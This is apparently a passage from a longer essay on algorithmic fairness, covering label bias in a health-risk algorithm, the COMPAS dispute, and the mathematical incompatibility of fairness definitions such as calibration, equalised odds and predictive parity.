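The best-known case of a classifier that met its training objective and failed its purpose comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose which patients with complex needs will get extra attention through special programs. By industry estimates, such software scored about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and training objective of one widely used piece of software, along with patients' later medical records.

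"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" examined software that scored patients for a program offering extra care. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's system automatically put forward patients in the top 3% of scores for the program and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors. The software was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care in a given year from insurance claims from the year before. It did not use race.

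The program predicted cost almost equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were in worse health. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

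Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a program that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate the needs of Black patients.

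To see how much the label mattered, they trained three new programs in the same way, each on a different label. For the 3% of patients each program ranked highest, the table gives their share of all costs, their share of all active chronic conditions, and the percentage who were Black.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
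| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Doctors could overrule the program, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and confirmed the result. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. By their measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and the new label cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, eight of the top US health insurers, two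 major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Researchers have since built tools to find biased labels earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes one, AEquity, and tests it on this case with a sample of 1,024 patients.

Whether the program failed depends on its purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable thing to predict, because the care programs were partly meant to save money. If saving money had been the only aim, predicted cost would have been closer to what the hospital wanted, though still not quite right, because extra attention can't prevent some costs. The number of chronic conditions is also a substitute for what the hospital ideally wanted to know, which was who would benefit most from the care program. It assumed that these were the sickest patients.

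### When a better prediction is a worse one

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that improving a program's predictions of a flawed label can do harm. Their main example is a program that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, when the court wants to know whether the person will commit another crime.

In a hypothetical example, two districts have equal populations. In each, half the residents commit an offence every year and the other half never do. Police in the heavily policed district arrest 80% of offenders each year and mistakenly arrest 20% of non-offenders. In the other district, they arrest 40% of offenders and 5% of non-offenders. The relevant group here is only the people whom police arrested last year.

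| | Heavily policed district | Other district |
|---|---|---|
| Will offend this year | 80% | 89% |
| Police will arrest them this year | 68% | 36% |

A program that uses the district as a feature predicts arrests better than one that doesn't. But it ranks the two sets of people in the wrong order for offending, because an arrest is weaker evidence of an offence in a district where police make so many. According to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, if a feature's correlations with the label (here, arrests) and the target (offending) have opposite signs, given the other features, a program trained on the label predicts the target better without that feature, at least when the feature enters the prediction linearly.

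Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether leaving out some features can improve a model's predictions, first using 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. Nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so they simulated the offences, and leaving out the neighbourhood helped only under some of the assumptions they tried. Health data gave firmer evidence because they included a measure of need. The researchers trained two models to predict cost, using an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to imitate their real one. One model used 150 features, and the other used the 128 that remained after past spending and demographic information were removed. At every model size they tried, the model with fewer features identified more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, as well as more Black patients.

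Cofone (2025), in the draft *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, concludes that accuracy is always relative to an outcome that somebody chose to predict. More arrest data of the same kind would make a program better at predicting arrests but would not narrow the gap between arrests and crimes.

### Does training give a classifier a function?

The health program's scores were right as estimates of cost but wrong as estimates of need. One could decide which they were by asking what the program's function was. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in the 1980s that a thing's proper function is the effect that explains why things of its kind survived and were copied. Hearts both pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, though nearly all of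 them fail to do so.

On this account, a device can misrepresent the world without malfunctioning. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things because doing so usually caught their ancestors a fly. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet has mistaken it for food, but its eyes and brain are doing what they were selected to do.

Fred Dretske described a harder case in 1986. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere that direction slopes downwards, away from surface water with enough oxygen to kill them. If someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets lead them up to the surface, where they die. Their evolutionary history is consistent with saying that a magnet there misrepresents the direction of safe water, and also with saying that it correctly indicates magnetic north, which is no longer useful to the bacterium.

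The health program's function is similarly ambiguous, but its history is clearer. Training kept weights because they predicted cost, not because they tracked need. If training fixes the program's function, that function was to predict cost, and a low score for a very sick Black patient did not misrepresent anything. Hospitals, however, adopted the program to find patients with complex needs. Millikan allows tools to get functions from their makers' intentions, and the same could hold for their users' intentions. Relative to the function of finding patients with complex needs, the low score was a misrepresentation.

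Philosophers could reasonably doubt that training gives a classifier any function of its own. Natural selection acts on populations whose members reproduce, while a training program usually adjusts one set of weights by calculation. The loss is also just a quantity that an engineer chose, whereas a frog that catches no flies will starve. On this view, any function the classifier has would come from the engineer, as a thermometer's comes from its maker.

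Neither doubt seems decisive. Dretske's account of learning doesn't require copying. It requires only that an internal state came to control behaviour because of what it indicated, and the weights of a trained classifier arguably meet that condition. The engineer's choice doesn't seem to rule out a function either, since herding is what a sheepdog's instincts are for even though breeders chose which dogs to keep.

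Even so, a function of this kind covers less than people tend to assume. In the example with 256 possible rules, R4 flags applicants of kind 7, but none of the records concerned such an applicant, so flagging them did not affect the loss. Training kept R4 for other reasons, and its effect on kind 7 is a side effect, as the heart's noise is a side effect of pumping. If a bank refuses these applicants and says that its classifier is doing what it was trained to do, it is claiming more than the training supports.

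Nor does a function justify itself: the London medical school's admissions program performed its function when it matched the staff's unfair choices.

### Kasy's objection: biased compared with whose goals?

The health program looks biased because it failed to find the patients its users wanted. In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of bias cover only faults like this one, which work against the decision-maker's own goals. He describes a company that wants to promote whoever will add most to its profits. Its program predicts that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that Jamal is more likely to care for elderly relatives, so the company promotes neither. An economist testifies that the program is unbiased because it maximises profit. In another example, a university accepts applicants from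 underrepresented groups with lower predicted grades than it requires of others, and an auditor finds it biased against John, a white applicant.

Such verdicts rest on an argument about profit. An employer pays a wage w and expects a candidate with features x to add m(x) to its profits. It maximises profit by hiring everyone for whom m(x) exceeds w. If it rejects some candidates with features x and hires others with features x′, even though m(x) is greater than m(x′), it could earn more by swapping them. When the two kinds of candidate differ only in their group, economists in the tradition of Gary Becker's 1957 work on discrimination call this bias. Kasy calls that label a sleight of hand, because the test protects the owners' profits while its name suggests that it protects the people turned away.

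Kasy would rather ask how decisions affect the welfare of the people involved, giving more weight to those who are worse off. For the bank, this means comparing how applicants fare with and without a loan. A bank that follows a strict threshold can't learn this from its own records, because it never makes different decisions about applicants who are alike.

He supports the objection with a theorem. If profits are close enough to their maximum, several standard measures of fairness, including equality of error rates, are nearly satisfied. But the maximum in question belongs to an employer who can see in advance exactly what each person will contribute. The signal detection example shows how much this matters. With equal costs, the best classifier gets 24% of applicants wrong. Group A's repayers are 40% of all applicants and group B's are 30%, so the theorem limits the gap between their rates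 of wrongful refusal to

0.24 × (1/0.4 + 1/0.3) = 1.4

Two rates can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. The actual gap is 15 percentage points, and a bank that closed it would make more mistakes and lose money. Requiring equal error rates can therefore conflict with profit whenever prediction is imperfect, which is nearly always the case.

Kasy also makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. Under most of these fairness measures, the decision-maker's goal counts as a good reason to treat people differently, and the only test is whether the differences in treatment match that goal. He makes an exception for demographic parity, which requires selecting equal shares of each group whatever the goal. If the hospitals had really wanted to predict cost, the program would have had almost no faults under a fairness definition based on that goal, and the same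 sick patients would have gone without help.

People can object to a decision on grounds other than their welfare, though. Refusing a loan may spare an applicant a debt she couldn't have managed, but she can still object that the bank judged her by her group.

### What "defect" means under each standard

| Standard | A defect is | What reveals it | What could fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | A wrong decision about one case | How that case turned out | Often nothing, if the features don't separate the cases |
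| Training objective | A rule that does worse than another the program could have found | Comparing rules on held-back records | Better training, or more records |
| Purpose of the users | A gap between what the classifier predicts and what its users need to know | A measure of the target that doesn't depend on the label | A different label, or sometimes fewer features |
| Claims of those judged | A decision that wrongs someone | Facts about its effects, with an argument about what people are owed | A different use of the scores, or no classifier |

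Saying that a classifier is doing what it was trained to do at most rebuts the claim that training went wrong. It does not address the complaint of a patient who was sicker than her score indicated. A change that fixes a classifier by one standard may also make it worse by another. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced total cost with chronic conditions as the label, the share of spending accounted for by patients with the top 3% of scores fell from 16.5% to 12.1%, which is a defect only if the aim was to find expensive patients.

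## The main fairness definitions and why they cannot all be met

People who agree that the bank should treat both groups fairly can still disagree about what has to be equal. Researchers have expressed the main answers as mathematical definitions, which conflict when the groups' base rates differ.

### Four definitions

Let Y be 1 for an applicant who defaults and 0 for one who repays. Let D be 1 if the classifier flags the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and let S be the applicant's score. P_A and P_B are probabilities within groups A and B, and a vertical bar means "given that".

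Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group:

P_A(D = 1) = P_B(D = 1)

The loan classifier flags 20% of group A and 40% of group B, so it violates demographic parity. This definition ignores who defaults, and a bank could satisfy it by flagging people at random.

Equalised odds requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P_A(D = 1 | Y = 0) = P_B(D = 1 | Y = 0)

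P_A(D = 0 | Y = 1) = P_B(D = 0 | Y = 1)

Only one of the loan classifier's two error rates is equal across the groups. It misses 40% of defaulters in both groups, but it wrongly flags 10% of repayers in group A and 26.7% in group B.

Predictive parity requires equal precision, so that a flag is equally good evidence of default in either group:

P_A(Y = 1 | D = 1) = P_B(Y = 1 | D = 1)

The loan classifier satisfies predictive parity because 60% of flagged applicants default in each group. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that predictive parity concerns people's outcomes given the decision, while equalised odds concerns the decision given their outcomes. A loan officer reviewing a flagged application wants to know how often flagged applicants default, whereas a reliable applicant wants to know how often the bank flags reliable applicants.

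Calibration within groups applies to scores. In each group, the share of defaulters among people with a given score must equal that score:

P_A(Y = 1 | S = s) = P_B(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version, in which a given score must correspond to the same default rate in both groups but need not equal that rate.

Predictive parity and calibration are similar, but a classifier can satisfy one without the other. Suppose the bank gives every flagged applicant a score of 0.6, which matches the default rate among flagged applicants in both groups. No single score is right for the applicants it didn't flag, because 80 out of 800 default in group A (10%) and 160 out of 600 in group B (26.7%). Calibrated scores can also violate predictive parity once the bank sets a threshold. If everyone above the threshold in group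 A scores 0.6, while half of those above it in group B score 0.6 and half score 0.9, then 60% of flagged applicants default in group A and 75% in group B.

### The COMPAS dispute

Two of these definitions came into conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used in US courts. The program, made by Northpointe, scored defendants from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The rates below are calculated from its counts.

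| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Rearrested, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Not rearrested, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

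ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe answered that precision was about the same for both groups, and that unequal error rates were a natural result of applying an unbiased score to groups whose scores are distributed differently. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. Castro's *Just Machines* observes that both sides were right about the facts. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

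In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica described its own figures wrongly. It wrote that 45% of Black defendants rated higher risk were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants. Those figures are actually the percentages of defendants not rearrested who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, so the error rate ProPublica described was higher for white defendants.

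Some critics objected that a cut-off of 5 was too low. Chouldechova found that the error rates still differed widely with a cut-off of 8, and also among defendants with few previous offences. Among people who weren't rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After adjustment for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

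The data had a fault that affected Northpointe's measure more than ProPublica's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that ProPublica's dataset contained too many people who had been rearrested, because it applied a two-year cut-off only to the others. Correcting this lowers the overall rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and also lowers precision. It barely changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who weren't rearrested, or the false negative rate, because the extra people don't affect the share of rearrested people with a low rating. Both sides also used arrests to measure crime, although Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes.

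### Chouldechova's identity

According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, four teams of researchers, working separately, concluded that a score could not satisfy both sides while rearrest rates differed between the groups being scored. Chouldechova's argument relies only on the definitions of the rates.

Take a group of N applicants with base rate p. It contains pN defaulters, and the classifier flags pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. Let PPV be the precision, also called the positive predictive value. For each flagged defaulter there are then (1 − PPV)/PPV flagged repayers. Multiplying these gives the number of flagged repayers, and dividing by the total number of repayers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

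FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the loan classifier, precision is 0.6 and the false negative rate is 0.4 in both groups, so only the first factor differs:

Group A: 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10

Group B: 0.4/0.6 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.267

The bank therefore can't keep precision and false negative rates as they are and also equalise the false positive rates. The one exception is when precision is 100%, because the middle factor is then zero and so are both false positive rates, whatever the base rates. For example, a classifier that flagged half the defaulters in each group and no repayers would satisfy predictive parity and equalised odds without being perfect. But most real classifiers flag some people wrongly.

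Chouldechova describes three ways to live with the constraint, each of which gives up one of the equalities. Suppose the bank leaves group A as it is, with precision of 60%, a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 10%. The possibilities for group B are:

| Equality given up | Defaulters flagged | Repayers flagged | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
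| False positive rates (the present classifier) | 240 | 160 | 60% | 40% | 26.7% |
| False negative rates | 90 | 60 | 60% | 77.5% | 10% |
| Precision | 240 | 60 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

The last row looks best, but it assumes the bank can separate group B's defaulters from its repayers much better than it does now. The identity determines which combinations of rates are arithmetically possible, but the applicants' features may not contain enough information to achieve a given combination.

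The identity also shows how far base rates explain the COMPAS figures. The odds of rearrest, p/(1 − p), were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates had been equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would also have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants, but it was 1.91 times as high. COMPAS gave a higher-risk rating to a larger share of rearrested Black defendants than of rearrested white defendants, which multiplied the ratio by 1.38. Its slightly higher precision for Black defendants multiplied the ratio by 0.85.

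So Northpointe was right that equal precision made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable, but with the same base rates the imbalance could have differed in size or form. Chouldechova estimates that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one at equal precision would require raising the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%. ProPublica reports that Chouldechova also gave up equal precision and reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both groups, with precision of 69% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The headline's "mathematically inevitable" is therefore too strong for the disparity that ProPublica had found, which followed from the choice to keep precision equal.

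### The theorem about scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a classifier with a fixed threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated within groups.
2. Defaulters have the same average score in both groups.
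3. Repayers have the same average score in both groups.

The conditions on averages adapt equalised odds to scores. They prevent a scoring method from giving reliable people in one group higher risk scores, on average, than reliable people in the other. The theorem is that a method can satisfy all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

The proof assumes calibration, so if 50 people in a group have a score of 0.3, 15 of them default. Their scores also add up to 15. The same holds for every other score, so the group's scores add up to its number of defaulters. The group's average score therefore equals its base rate, p.

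Now let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of repayers. Since defaulters make up a share p of the group, its average score is also px + (1 − p)y. So

p = px + (1 − p)y, or equivalently y = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p)

This gives y = (1 − x)/4 in group A, where p is 0.2, and y = 2(1 − x)/3 in group B, where p is 0.4. If x and y are the same in both groups, the two expressions must be equal, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0. Since scores can't go above 1 or below 0, every defaulter must then score 1 and every repayer 0.

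The loan table illustrates the conflict. Suppose the bank calibrates its two-valued score by giving unflagged applicants 0.1 in group A and 0.267 in group B, and flagged applicants 0.6 in both. Defaulters' scores then average 0.40 in group A and 0.47 in group B, and repayers' scores average 0.15 and 0.36. Each score matches the default rate among the applicants who receive it, but the average score for repayers is more than twice as high in group B as in group A.

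The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a loan officer who writes down probabilities by hand. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the scoring method uses the exact default rate for every combination of features, so more records of the same kind would not resolve the conflict, although new features might bring predictions closer to perfect.

Researchers knew of similar conflicts long before machine learning became common. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) cites work from the 1960s and 1970s on tests used by schools and employers, in which researchers proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that no test could meet them all.

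### Conflicts with demographic parity

Demographic parity, which requires equal shares of each group to receive a given decision, also conflicts with the other definitions. Neither side in the COMPAS dispute asked for equal shares of Black and white defendants to receive a higher-risk rating, but people more often want equal shares in hiring or university admissions. If scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates must have different average scores.

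With equalised odds, the share of a group that the classifier flags is

p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

If the false negative rate were 40% and the false positive rate 10% in both groups, the bank would flag 20% of group A and 30% of group B. This 10-percentage-point difference equals the gap in base rates, 0.2, times the gap between a defaulter's and a repayer's chance of a flag, 0.6 − 0.1. The difference in flag rates disappears only if defaulters and repayers are equally likely to get a flag, which would make the classifier useless.

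*Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that a yes/no classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. The bank could keep its flags in group A unchanged and halve those in group B, from 400 to 200, while keeping precision at 60%. It would then flag 20% of each group, but it would catch only 120 of group B's 400 defaulters, or 30%, compared with 60% in group A. When flagging rates and precision are equal across groups, the share of defaulters caught in each group is inversely proportional to its base rate. Among unflagged applicants, 10% would default in group A and 35% in group B.

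### Equal base rates and perfect prediction

The two exceptions in the Kleinberg theorem, equal base rates and perfect prediction, are possible, but neither gives the bank much immediate help. If base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score satisfies all three conditions but doesn't distinguish between applicants. A more informative score may or may not satisfy them, depending on what information the features contain about each group. Perfect prediction is impossible whenever people with identical records behave differently.

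However, a classifier can help change base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies a model in which people decide whether to comply with a requirement based on how burdensome it is and what they gain from a favourable classification. Once error rates are equal, a designer can get predictive parity by adjusting the stakes until both groups comply equally often. If compliance is generally more burdensome for one group, that group needs higher stakes, so the designer can satisfy both statistical measures only by treating the groups unequally in another respect. In lending, for example, the bank might have to offer group B a larger reward for repaying.

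### How close a classifier can get

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and many people would accept a small difference. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that satisfying their conditions approximately requires base rates that are approximately equal or prediction that is approximately perfect. The averaging argument in their proof also gives a figure. If the average scores of defaulters differ between the groups by at most ε, and so do those of repayers, then in each group

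x − y ≥ 1 − ε/|p_A − p_B|

With a tolerance of 0.05 and base rates of 20% and 40%, x − y must be at least 0.75. Group A would meet this if, for example, defaulters averaged 0.80 and repayers 0.05. With the two-valued loan score, the difference is only 0.25 in group A and 0.11 in group B, so the score is far too inaccurate.

The definitions are easier to satisfy together if the bank cares about precision at one threshold and not about calibration at every score. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the arithmetically possible combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision for two groups when each rate may differ between them by a set amount. When they allowed no difference, they found solutions only for equal base rates. When they allowed differences of 5 percentage points, they found many solutions for base rates less than 20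 points apart, especially when both were near 50%. Chouldechova had already noted that allowing small differences in precision permits a wide range of error rates for COMPAS.

Even the loan example, with its 20-point gap, has a solution within 5 points:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 120 of 200 | 220 of 400 |
| Repayers flagged | 40 of 800 | 60 of 600 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 45% |
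| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| Precision | 75% | 78.6% |

This classifier would be much better than the bank's present one. Yet a repayer in group B would be twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A, about the ratio ProPublica objected to. A tolerance in percentage points can allow a large ratio when the rates are low, so someone has to decide whether the difference or the ratio matters.

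Bell and colleagues also looked for solutions in five real datasets. For each task, they asked whether any selection of a given size, with 30% of its members selected by mistake, would keep the three rates close enough across groups.

| Task | Groups compared | Largest gap in base rates | Selection sizes that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Taiwan | Women and men | 3.3 points | All |
| Ukrainian exam, Ukraine | Women and men | 6.4 points | None |
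| German exam, Ukraine | Rural and urban pupils | 18.4 points | None |
| Travel time, New York | Four racial groups | 20.6 points | 5–55% of people |
| Diabetes risk, Bangladesh | Women and men | 45.3 points | 5–10% of people |

Whether a solution exists evidently depends on more than the gap in base rates. The two exam outcomes were also rare, at 7% and 11% overall, which fits the finding that solutions are easier to find when base rates are near 50%.

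These experiments establish less than the paper's title suggests, because the search used the actual outcomes to pick people. Bell and colleagues point out that if a suitable selection exists, some rule would produce it, such as a list of the chosen people. But a bank can't write that list before it knows who will default. The results show that a selection nearly fair by all three measures is often mathematically possible, but not that a program could learn to make one from the features it has.

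Smola and Smola measure the cost of approximation for demographic parity and equalised odds together. For a yes/no classifier, the gap in flagging rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must be at least

|p_A − p_B| × |(1 − FNR) − FPR|

where the last factor measures how well the classifier separates defaulters from repayers, in whichever group it does this better. For the loan classifier that is group A, where the factor is 0.5, so the two gaps must add up to at least 10 points. They actually add up to about 37. The theorem therefore explains only part of the inequality, although it doesn't guarantee that the bank's data would allow anything better.

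### Conflicting statistics and fairness

Meeting a list of definitions would not settle whether a classifier is fair, even when base rates are equal. Smola and Smola's title theorem states that if two groups' features have different distributions, a classifier can pass any finite list of comparisons and still fail another. For example, the bank might flag equal shares of groups A and B while flagging far more of group B's renters than group A's. But any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness under the theorem, including differences that nobody would complain about. The theorem shows that no finite list can prove that two groups are alike in every respect, but it does not show that the bank has treated someone unfairly.

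In a 2018 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben Green and Lily Hu similarly argue that calling the statistical incompatibility in the earlier theorems an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". The proofs derive facts about rates from other facts about rates. The conclusion that no imperfect classifier can be fair when base rates differ needs the further premise that fairness requires all the conflicting equalities.

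## Whether any fairness definition shows which classifiers are biased

Fairness may not require all the conflicting equalities. If only one definition is correct, the bank can satisfy it and ignore the others, and could calculate from its records whether its classifier is biased. Philosophers have looked for such a definition mainly by inventing classifiers that seem clearly fair or unfair and checking which equalities hold for them.

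### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests eleven fairness definitions on a single invented case. Each person in a population gets a random coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then goes to a randomly chosen room, one of two. A program predicts whether each person's coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

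Room A ends up with 12 people whose coins are labeled 0.75 and 8 whose coins are labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. For simplicity, the coins land heads at exactly the labeled rates, so each room of 20 people gets 10 heads and the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
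| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Correct share of "heads" predictions (precision) | 75% | 60% |
| Correct share of "tails" predictions | 87.5% | 60% |
| Wrong share of all predictions | 20% | 40% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
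| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row's definition requires the two rooms to match, and they don't match in any row. The program ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact about each coin, its chance of landing heads, and no other program could be expected to predict better. Hedden concludes that the program is perfectly fair, so fairness can't require any of these ten equalities. Calibration within groups is the only possible requirement left, because in both rooms a person's score is the coin's real chance of landing heads. The rooms differ because most of room A's coins are easy to predict and room B's are close to even, not because of unequal base rates, which cause the conflicts in the incompatibility theorems.

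One objection is that guessing about a coin hurts nobody. Hedden answers that prizes could depend on the predictions without the program being unfair to anyone because of their room. *People are not coins*, by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, objects that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints (Hertweck, 2023). Borrowers do differ from coins in a way that matters, because a coin's label describes that coin, while a loan score describes how other people with similar records behaved, and the bank chose which records to keep. The bank may have chosen features that separate defaulters from repayers well in group A and badly in group B. This can't happen with the coins, because the label contains everything there is to know.

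Hedden's partial answer replaces the coins with any behaviour that a calibrated program predicts, such as default, and assigns people to two rooms at random. The error rates may then differ between the rooms without the program being unfair to anyone on account of their room. But the groups are still rooms, which have no history of oppression and no effect on anyone's income. Hedden admits this and replies that a single fair case in which an equality fails is enough to show that the equality isn't necessary for fairness.

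That is logically correct, but it doesn't rule out narrower claims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Hedden's program can't violate this standard, since nobody could improve it. Random assignment would also almost never produce such different rooms, and when real groups differ this much, chance is rarely the explanation. Of the about 138 billion ways to send 20 of these 40 people to room A, only one gives exactly this split.

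### Whether calibrated scores mean the same for everyone

Hedden argues for calibration on the grounds that, without it, a loan officer would have to interpret the same score differently depending on the applicant's group. For example, a score of 0.3 might go with a 20% default rate in group A and a 40% rate in group B. Many writers express the argument by saying that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for both groups.

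Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that fairness definitions don't show which classifiers are biased, because everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, everyone in eight equally large sets of people has a risk score of 8. The table shows what share of each set has the predicted outcome.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
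| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% |

The first four rows each average 80%, so the score is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together. It isn't calibrated by sex. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, has an 80% chance of the outcome based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these probabilities her score represents. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person's probability depends on the class they are placed in, and the numbers don't determine which class is right.

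Calibrating the score for more groups helps, but a score can't be calibrated for every group unless prediction is perfect. If 30 of the 100 people with a score of 0.3 default, those 30 are also a group, with a default rate of 100%. Hu adds that anyone with a method for finding the right class for each person could look up that class's rate directly and wouldn't need calibration to interpret the score.

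Calibration could be defended on the grounds that scores mean the same for each group on average, but Hu thinks this is little comfort to someone whose own score is misleading. If scores are calibrated by group, a loan officer who knows an applicant's score learns nothing more about the risk of default from the applicant's group. That is useful if the officer would otherwise be tempted to mark down everyone in group B, but the guarantee covers only group membership and no other information about the applicant.

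A classifier can also be calibrated while judging people only by their group. Suppose the bank knows nothing about its applicants except their group. The only calibrated scores are then 0.2 for everyone in group A and 0.4 for everyone in group B, so a reliable applicant from group B gets twice the score of a reliable applicant from group A. Hedden discusses a similar case with unlabelled coins. If fairness can't require both calibration and ignoring the group, Hedden would rather drop the requirement to ignore the group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, by contrast, compares classifiers with ordinary hiring and suggests that when base rates differ, it is sometimes right in principle to equalise error rates afterwards, even if this sacrifices calibration.

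### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva's alternative, base rate tracking, concerns only group averages. As defined in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024), it requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. The bank's average score for group B should therefore be 0.2 higher than its average for group A. On this view, treating groups differently requires a matching difference in their behaviour, and Eva considers it just as unfair to treat groups alike when their risks differ.

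Calibrated scores always pass this test, since each group's average score equals its base rate. Uncalibrated scores can pass as well. If the base rates were 0.2 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and everyone in A scored 0.3 and everyone in B scored 0.5, all the scores would be 0.1 too high, but the difference between the groups' averages would still match the difference between their base rates. Eva also allows a version that compares ratios, and these scores fail it, because B's base rate is twice A's but 0.5 is less than twice 0.3.

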